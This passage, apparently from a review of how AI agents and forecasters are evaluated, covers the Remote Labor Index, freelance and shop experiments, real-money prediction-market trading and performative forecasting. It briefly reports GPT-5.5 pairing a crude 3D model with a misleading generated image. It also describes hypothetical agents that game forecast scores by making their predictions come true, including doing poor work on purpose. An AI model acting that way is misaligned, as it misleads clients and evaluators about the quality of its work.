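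Terzolo, Yi and colleagues, in *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, also used past jobs in which the client had accepted the work. Average payouts ranged from $35 to $250. In the experiments with writing jobs, agents revised their drafts after people commented on them. This is closer to ordinary freelance work, where a client can ask for changes before paying. But no sale depended on the revisions, because the original clients had already bought a person's work.

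### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work, including animation, product design, architecture and audio. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it. They recruited 358 freelancers, bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, and narrowed 550 projects to a final set of 240, including some from other sources. Each project consists of a brief, any files needed for the work, and the professional's finished product. The professionals also reported each project's price (mean $633, median $200) and how long it took (mean 28.9 hours).

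An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version without asking questions. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. The evaluators aren't the clients, and they spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison. Their verdict is therefore a judgment rather than an outcome, although the projects are ones that somebody once bought.

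Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of it would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The researchers' audits are more convincing. They rechecked every AI product that had passed. They also regraded a random sample of 50 comparisons and found no product that evaluators had wrongly failed. That result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the share of projects that the best agent completed.

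The Remote Labor Index also doesn't measure how often a second freelancer's work would pass, because each project has one professional product, which counts as acceptable by definition. METR measured a baseline of this kind for code.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. By July 2026 the rate was 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could grade before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%.

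Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals. A textbook approximation for 240 projects gives intervals of about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 5% to 13% for Opus 4.8. The increase since 2025 is far too large to be due to chance, but the agents also had more resources in 2026. In the original test, an average attempt used $2.34 of computing, and the limit was $30. In 2026, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. The limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which is a large share of the median project's price.

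The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match the human verdicts on earlier models and then applied it to two new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators passed 6.25% and 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model of a redesigned bathroom along with a realistic picture of the room that it had made with an image generator. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to inspect the 3D file, and AI systems are still bad at operating the software needed to do so.

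The automation rate also depends on which projects are included. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs, so the rate is lower than it would be for freelance work as a whole. They also left out search-engine optimization because nobody can judge it until search rankings change, which excludes some of the work for which a later outcome would be the natural test. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the remaining tasks are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession.

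### When a few expensive jobs decide the score

Scoring by dollars earned instead of jobs completed makes a score less reliable, because much of the total can come from a few expensive jobs. SWE-Lancer's jobs were priced from $50 to $32,000, so the most expensive one counted as much as 640 of the cheapest.

Suppose a benchmark has nine projects worth $200 each and one worth $4,200, for a total of $6,000. Agent A completes the nine cheap ones and earns $1,800, or 30% of the money. Agent B completes only the expensive one and earns 70%. If the grader wrongly rejected that project, B's score would fall to zero.

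A standard formula shows how much information is lost. If an agent has the same chance of success on every project, the price-weighted score is as noisy as a plain success rate over

(sum of prices)² / (sum of squared prices) = 6,000² / (9 × 200² + 4,200²) = 2 projects.

The same thing happened on a small scale in the Remote Labor Index. Grok 4 completed five projects and "earned" $858, while GPT-5 completed four and "earned" $1,180. With a different set of tools, GPT-5 completed two projects and "earned" $858, the same as Grok 4.

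Weighting tasks by price makes sense for estimating how much paid work AI could replace. It is less suitable for measuring ability, because a price mostly reflects how much work a job takes a person. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer.

### What is known about paying clients

No published study seems to have sold a controlled set of AI-made work to real clients and reported how many accepted it, asked for revisions or paid, so the available evidence is indirect.

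In a survey for *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 79% of freelancers said they used AI in their work. Among clients, 81% encouraged at least some use of AI, but only 5% wanted it to do the whole job. The freelancing platforms offered no tools for detecting AI use, and clients rated their own ability to recognize it only slightly above the middle of a five-point scale. Payments on these platforms therefore reflect a mixture of human and AI work in unknown proportions.

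9am.works' *Can AI agents replace freelancers?* describes an experiment that Upwork published in November 2025, which probably used much the same simple jobs as *UpBench*. Adding a human expert raised agents' completion rates by up to 70%. This best-case figure is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 34% of projects. Upwork has a commercial interest in the result because its business depends on human freelancers.

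Some developers have let agents look for work by themselves, but the accounts are unverified. According to Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced*, one agent won seven contracts and received $14.99 for them, then lost $12.60 of it when clients disputed the work. An evaluator who counted only the initial payments would have recorded seven successes. On another marketplace, which claimed to have 32,000 agents online, clients had paid about $2,400 in total since its launch. *25 Bids, 0 Acceptances*, a blog post in the name of an AI agent, Aurora, describes 25 unsuccessful bids on one marketplace. Those rejections don't measure the quality of the agent's work, because no client ever saw any.

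Researchers running a proper field study would also have to decide what to tell the clients. Some clients will refuse work they know an AI did, whatever its quality (14% of those in the survey discouraged any use of AI), but hiding the AI's role would deceive them. Acceptance also depends on price. A client may be happy with a rough logo for $10 and refuse the same logo for $200, so acceptance shows only that the work was worth its price to the client.

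### Shops and bargains

When an AI system runs a business, its profit depends on the decisions of many customers instead of one. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025, choosing the stock and setting the prices. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some goods below cost and gave discounts to customers who asked for them. A test of separate tasks could easily miss these mistakes. But the result comes from one shop and one month, and the customers were Anthropic employees, who were not typical shoppers.

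Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a second experiment, from December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings on their behalf. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then handed over the goods.

The total shows that the agents could complete sales, but not that they bargained well. If a seller's agent gets $60 for a bicycle instead of $40, the seller is $20 better off and the buyer is $20 worse off. To measure bargaining skill, an evaluator would need to know what each side would have accepted. Participants also said they would pay for a similar service, which is weaker evidence than paying for one.

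### Trading with real money

An AI system can make money on a prediction market only by finding wrong prices, and the outcome of each event settles the bet. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026, and all six lost money. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes, but each could put no more than 15% of its account into one market.

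| Model | January 12 to February 14 | February 15 to March 9 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% |

The figures for the second period are each model's final balance divided by its balance on February 14. The ranking nearly reversed from the first period, and the two models that lost the most in the first period lost the least in the second. Zhang and colleagues chose the dividing date after seeing the data, and six models are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer who picked a model based on the first month's results would have chosen badly. The end date matters just as much. On February 6, Grok 4.20 was up 15.5%, and a test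 that ended that day would have made it look able to beat the market.

A model that forecasts exactly as well as the market will lose money if it trades often, so losses don't prove that a model forecasts badly. If the model and the market both give an event a 60% chance, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents and is worth 60 cents, so buying it brings no expected profit. Trading still costs the model money, because it buys at a slightly higher price than it can sell for. The gap is often 2 to 5 cents, and Claude Opus 4.5 made 886 trades.

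The same models also traded on Polymarket with real money from February 9 to March 9, where they could choose from all the site's markets instead of a fixed list. Zhang and colleagues report an average loss of 1.1%, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi in the same four weeks. They couldn't tell whether the models chose better markets or Polymarket's prices were easier to trade against. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best result of the six, 0.00%, because it made no trades.

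A model can win more often and still earn less, because profit also depends on the price it pays. On Polymarket, 71.4% of Grok 4.20's settled positions made money, but the model lost 1.85% overall. It made only 18 trades, so that must be 5 of 7 positions or 10 of 14. GLM-4.7 won on 10.5% of its positions and lost 0.09%. A trader who pays 80 cents for contracts that win 71% of the time will lose money, while one who pays 10 cents for contracts that win 10.5% of the time will roughly break even.

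Returns are also much noisier than forecasting scores. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a trader knows that the event has a 55% chance of happening. The trader earns an average of 10 cents per dollar staked, which is a very large advantage, but each bet either doubles the money or loses all of it. Showing reliably that this trader does better than break even would take almost 800 independent bets of equal size. The six models settled 700 positions on Kalshi between them, and many of those were on the same events.

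### The profits people hear about

Some developers of forecasting systems report large gains. Theo Summer, a cofounder of the startup Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The Hindustan Times gives the sum as $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in the site's history. The result is well known because of that ranking, and newspapers don't write about the many people who started with $35 and lost it.

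A simple calculation estimates how often luck alone would produce such a result. In a game with fair odds, a gambler's expected balance never changes. Someone who starts with $35 and keeps playing until they have either $1.94 million or nothing therefore has a 35/1,940,000 chance of reaching the $1.94 million, or about 1 in 55,000. If a million people tried it, about 18 would succeed without any skill. The real number would be smaller, because trading costs money and few people would keep risking everything they had won.

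Luck probably isn't the main explanation for Summer's gain, though. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI systems profit from speed and diligence, because they can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced contracts, while a person might need several hours to study one market. Knowing the number of separate bets would help settle the question, since luck could easily explain a few winning long shots but not hundreds of small gains.

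Even a profit that comes from skill may not last. Summer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and other people now had similar systems. His cofounder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects AI forecasters to dominate these markets soon. If he is right, a system with the same ability will earn less next year, so profits from different years don't show whether AI forecasting has improved. Preseen's AI also had uneven results in the Metaculus Cup, where it came third in the spring and was about 40th partway through the summer.

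Companies also choose which results to publicize. By September 2026, FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio, and Astral Codex Ten had heard from a startup founder who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Both claims may be true, but a company that sells forecasts has little reason to mention an account that lost money.

Selection can also happen within a single study. The summary of *Prediction Arena* highlights Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6.02% return on Polymarket, the best of any model. That return came from three days of trading with simulated money, in which every order went through, whereas the exchanges often rejected real orders because nobody would take the other side. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06% on Polymarket over the same three days. Zhang and colleagues warn that chance alone can produce differences of about 5% in so short a time. With ten models on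 two platforms, the best result was likely to look impressive by chance.

Evaluators can prevent this by listing every account, its stake and its closing date before trading starts, and reporting all the results. *Prediction Arena* comes closest to this with its six main Kalshi accounts, because Zhang and colleagues reported every one, including the worst.

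## Which questions can later events not settle?

Bets on prediction markets usually resolve within months. Other questions take decades to resolve, or have no outcome that an evaluator could look up. Evaluators can often substitute a related question that does resolve, but it tests only part of what they wanted to know.

### Events decades away

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is a set of forecasting questions that stays open until July 2100. The main question is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before then. Nobody can score the answers in time to use them, and a forecaster with a good record on questions that resolve within weeks may not be as accurate on these.

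A partial solution is to look for earlier events that would change the long-range forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risks of AI and turned the warning signs they named into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast for 2100.

A good indicator has to be both revealing and reasonably likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a distant event a 10% chance, and thinks an indicator with a 20% chance of occurring would raise this to 30%. If the indicator doesn't occur, her forecast should fall to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Finding out whether the indicator occurs would move her forecast by 8 percentage points on average. An indicator that would raise her forecast to 60% but has only a 1% chance of occurring would move it by about 1 point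 on average.

Judging by how much only eight forecasters expected to learn from them, the institute's questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). When the questions resolve, evaluators can score the forecasts for 2030 and check whether the forecasters change their minds as they said they would. They still won't know whether the outcomes in 2030 made the event in 2100 more likely.

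### Conditions that never occur

A conditional question might ask how likely a stock-market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. If they lose, the question has no answer, and a prediction market has to refund the bets. As calculated earlier, it takes about 660 resolved questions to distinguish a correct forecast of 70% from one of 60%. If each condition has a 10% chance of occurring, the evaluator needs about 6,600 conditional questions to get 660 that resolve.

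An evaluator can avoid cancelled questions by asking for the probability of each combination of election winner and crash or no crash, since exactly one of the four will happen. If a forecaster gives 5% to a Democratic win with a crash and 45% to a Democratic win without one, she implies a 10% chance of a crash if the Democrats win. However, this doesn't recover the missing information. Her logarithmic score can be split into two parts:

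ln P(winner and market result) = ln P(winner) + ln P(market result, given the winner).

If the Republicans win, her score depends on the chance she gave them of winning and on her forecast for the market under the Republicans. The 10% doesn't affect it.

In the 2024 version of ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues found that models did significantly worse on questions about pairs of events than on questions about single events. With pairs included, GPT-4o had the best Brier score of any model, 0.130, compared with 0.076 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The superforecasters hadn't answered the pairs, so the researchers estimated their forecasts for pairs by multiplying the separate probabilities as if the events were unrelated, which probably understates their skill.

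According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions again in about late 2025, and the systems again did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. They seemed not to fully understand what conditional questions meant. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement but wouldn't guess whether current systems are better than an average smart person. This account is second-hand and gives no figures. The institute is working on a benchmark that should give a clearer answer.

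### Two worlds, only one of which happened

People who ask whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win usually want to know whether a Democratic win would *cause* it to do badly. Astral Codex Ten points out that these are different questions. A bad economy under a Republican president could help the Democrats win and then continue after the election. In this made-up example, the winner has no effect on the economy at all:

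| Economy before the election | Chance that the Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy afterward, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 75% | 60% |
| Good | 25% | 20% |

Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before an election. Whoever wins, the chance of a bad economy afterward is 60% if it was already bad and 20% if it was good. If the Democrats win, there is a 75% chance that it was already bad, so the chance of a bad economy afterward is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. If the Republicans win, there is a 25% chance that it was already bad, so the chance of a bad economy afterward is 30%. A forecaster who says 50% and 30% is right, but a voter who took the difference as the effect of electing Democrats would be wrong, because it comes from the state of the economy before the election.

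Asking about each starting point separately solves the problem here, because the forecast after a bad economy is 60% whoever wins. The institute's experts suggested extending this to more variables. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is impractical for people but easy for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The forecaster also has to include every important common cause, and only one of the 1,024 combinations will have an outcome.

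Agreement between models is a poor substitute for testing their predictions. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, an economic forecaster asked models to predict the economy under different election results. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini predicted effects in the same direction, but two models from one company may make the same mistakes. The forecaster knew of no backtest of such predictions.

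A randomised trial can show what would have happened without a treatment when there are many people or places and researchers can assign the treatment at random. The two groups are then alike on average, including in ways nobody measured, so the untreated group shows what would have happened to the treated one. This is why Vivalt could score the models' predictions of treatment effects in economics. The method also requires that treating one person doesn't affect the others much. It can't be used for the result of a national election, because nobody can assign the winner at random and there is only one country to observe. Even a good trial gives only an average effect, so it can't show whether a particular patient would have recovered without the drug.

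In a simulation, researchers can observe what happens both with and without a change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete for territory and technology. The researchers saved each game at turn 60, gave forecasters a written report on it, and asked about events up to 210 turns later. For causal questions, they changed one thing in a copy of the saved game, such as making one civilization a republic or giving it 500 gold, and continued the game.

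In these pilot tests, all nine models forecast the altered game slightly better when told about the change, with gains of 0.013 to 0.062. But they may still have understood its effects poorly. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without the change to a republic and 0.360 with it, which is worse than always answering 50%. It scored 0.165 when an irrelevant condition was added to the question, so the conditional wording didn't cause the worse score.

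Lee and colleagues describe the causal tests as demonstrations. Their main set of 4,655 yes-or-no questions comes from only 11 games, so many of the answers depend on the same events. They propose playing each saved game many times and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens, which would remove much of the luck. It is not yet known how well skill at Freeciv, where the opponents follow fixed rules, carries over to real politics.

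### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A forecaster might expect a central bank to cut interest rates because its governor is about to resign. If the bank cuts rates because inflation fell, the forecast gets the same score as if its reasoning had been right. Forecasters are rarely right by luck for long, but a shortcut such as copying market prices can work throughout a test and then fail on questions that have no market.

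*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) scores the evidence and reasoning behind a forecast as well as its accuracy. It is a backtest with 345 resolved questions and a frozen archive. An AI agent submits a probability, its sources and, in some versions, a diagram of dated events with arrows from expected causes to their effects. Another AI agent, which knows the outcome, then collects articles and draws a reference diagram of what led to it. One question was whether ChatGPT would reach a billion users. The answer was no, and the reference diagram shows which events made that more or less likely.

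Chi and colleagues calculate three kinds of score:

- The outcome scores are the usual ones, including accuracy and the Brier score.
- *Source precision* measures the evidence. It is the share of the agent's sources that also appear in the collection made with hindsight, so an agent with six of its ten sources in the collection gets 60%.
- *Key-event recall* measures the reasoning. It is the share of the five most influential events in the reference diagram that the agent also identified, with a similar description and a date within seven days.

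Chi and colleagues tested six models on 120 of the questions, leaving out any whose answer a model might have learned in training. Models answered 58.7% correctly from memory and 68.8% when they could search the archive. Accuracy fell to 64.4% when they also had to draw a diagram. The researchers suggest that the models found relevant evidence but had trouble turning it into a probability.

When agents both searched and drew diagrams, source precision was 62.6% for correct forecasts and 48.0% for incorrect ones. When they only searched, it was 63.7% and 61.5%, respectively. Key-event recall was 10.8% for correct forecasts and 8.0% for incorrect ones. Even correct forecasts identified an average of only about 0.5 of the five key events, though the strict matching rule probably missed some.

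The reference diagrams aren't very reliable. Human reviewers accepted only 336 of 492 events, and rejected 113 because the event seemed to be made up, had the wrong date or lacked support in the cited article. They didn't check every causal link. If something unlikely happens, an agent that cited solid evidence against it may also get a low evidence score, because the reference collection focuses on what led to the actual outcome. The score is useful for finding forecasts with irrelevant sources, but a low score doesn't prove that the reasoning was bad.

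### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose an AI system warns that a city has an 80% chance of a measles outbreak. The city vaccinates more children and no outbreak follows. The system gets a penalty of 0.64 for a warning that may have been correct and useful.

Sometimes no published probability can be correct. Suppose the chance of an outbreak is 80% if a city does nothing and 10% if it vaccinates, and the city vaccinates whenever the forecast is at least 50%. A forecast of 50% or more makes the true chance 10%, while a lower forecast leaves it at 80%.

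*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies such cases and proposes conditional forecasts as a solution. A forecast of 80% without vaccination and 10% with it can be correct whatever the city does. But evaluators can check only the forecast for the choice the city made. If the city always vaccinates, a system could overstate the danger of not vaccinating with no effect on its score.

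A forecast can also make itself come true. Suppose a bank's customers trust a forecaster. If she gives the bank a 20% chance of failing, few of them withdraw their money and 20% is correct. If she says 95%, they panic and 95% is correct. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 in the first case and 0.0475 in the second, so she scores better with the forecast that makes the bank likely to fail. Proper scoring rules encourage honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the event.

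The problem is more direct when the forecaster can bring about the outcome it predicts. A trading system that predicts a price above 60 cents on Friday can buy contracts until the price gets there, if few other people are trading. A coding agent that predicts its own pull request will fail can ensure that it does by doing poor work.

The simplest remedies are to ask only about events the system can't influence and to keep its forecasts secret until the outcomes are known. But a secret warning is useless, so evaluators could instead publish warnings in some randomly chosen cities and withhold them in others. Outcomes in the cities without warnings would show how accurate the forecasts were, and comparing the two groups of cities would show whether the warnings helped. However, withholding a warning about a serious danger would be hard to justify.

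### Questions with no outcome

No later event shows whether an argument is fair or a proof is illuminating. Software can check that a formal proof is correct, but a correct proof may not help anyone understand why the theorem is true. An evaluator could give two proofs to randomly chosen groups of students and see which group does better on a related problem. This is a useful measure of how well each proof teaches those students, but an expert might learn more from the proof that helped the students less.

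It is harder to check whether an argument is fair. An evaluator can count how many readers change their minds, but a misleading argument can be very persuasive. A better test would be to ask the people the argument criticises whether it describes their views accurately, although they may have reasons to say no even if it does. Someone still has to judge the argument. Evaluators can test the judges on cases with known answers, such as arguments with planted misquotations, but this doesn't show that the judges can recognise subtler unfairness.

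### Does forecasting accuracy measure general ability?

If success at forecasting reflected a general ability to reason, it would also be evidence of how well an AI answers questions that outcomes can't settle. Bastani and colleagues consider forecasting a valuable proxy for general intelligence because it involves gathering information, reasoning about causes and weighing probabilities.

The scores give this some support. Karger and colleagues found that models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, tended to have lower (better) Brier scores (correlation −0.68). On the yes-or-no questions in ForecastBench-Sim, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.48 with Epoch's capabilities index across 31 models. But newer models are better at most things, so scores on any two tests will be correlated if both rise over time, even if the tests measure different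 abilities. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative.

The choice of questions also limits what a forecasting score can show. ForecastBench's original question bank drew heavily on ACLED's conflict counts, and Paleka and colleagues show that more than half of its Polymarket questions were about sports. Sampling equal numbers of questions from each source can't fully correct this, because the dataset questions included none about politics and only one about science and technology.

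A skewed set of questions can change which system looks better. Suppose system A has a Brier score of 0.10 on statistical trends and 0.24 on politics, while system B scores 0.15 on both. Lower scores are better, so A beats B with an average of 0.128 if 80% of the questions are about trends, but does worse than B with 0.212 if 80% are about politics. Models can still learn general skills from skewed data. Paleka and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a collection of pictures that includes many dog breeds, where models still learn to recognise features useful for other images. They found little evidence of similar transfer in forecasting.

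The type of question also affects whether more capable models do better. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had models give a range of possible values for quantities in Freeciv, such as a civilization's wealth, and scored them with the *continuous ranked probability score*, which adds up the Brier penalty over every possible threshold. More capable models did better 30 turns ahead (rank correlation 0.67) but worse 210 turns ahead (−0.42). On yes-or-no questions, more capable models did better.

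The two results differ because a yes-or-no score doesn't show how far off an estimate was, as in the earlier example of Tesla's deliveries. Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models detected accelerating growth sooner and raised their highest estimates to match it, so they were further off when the growth stopped. Forecasts for 1,339 measles seasons in American states before the vaccine showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 twenty weeks ahead.

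Knowing more about the subject didn't always help. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. Telling models which country's COVID-19 figures they were looking at did fix the problem. The problem didn't arise with influenza or with simulated series that grew steadily before crashing, so it seems to be limited to growth that accelerates and then breaks. A benchmark of only yes-or-no questions would not have revealed it.

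The best forecasters can also be wrong about a whole subject. According to Astral Codex Ten, both superforecasters and leading AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. The usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly may work badly in a field that changes so quickly. Some experts instead think the misses are one large error repeated across related questions, which would make them much weaker evidence against the method.
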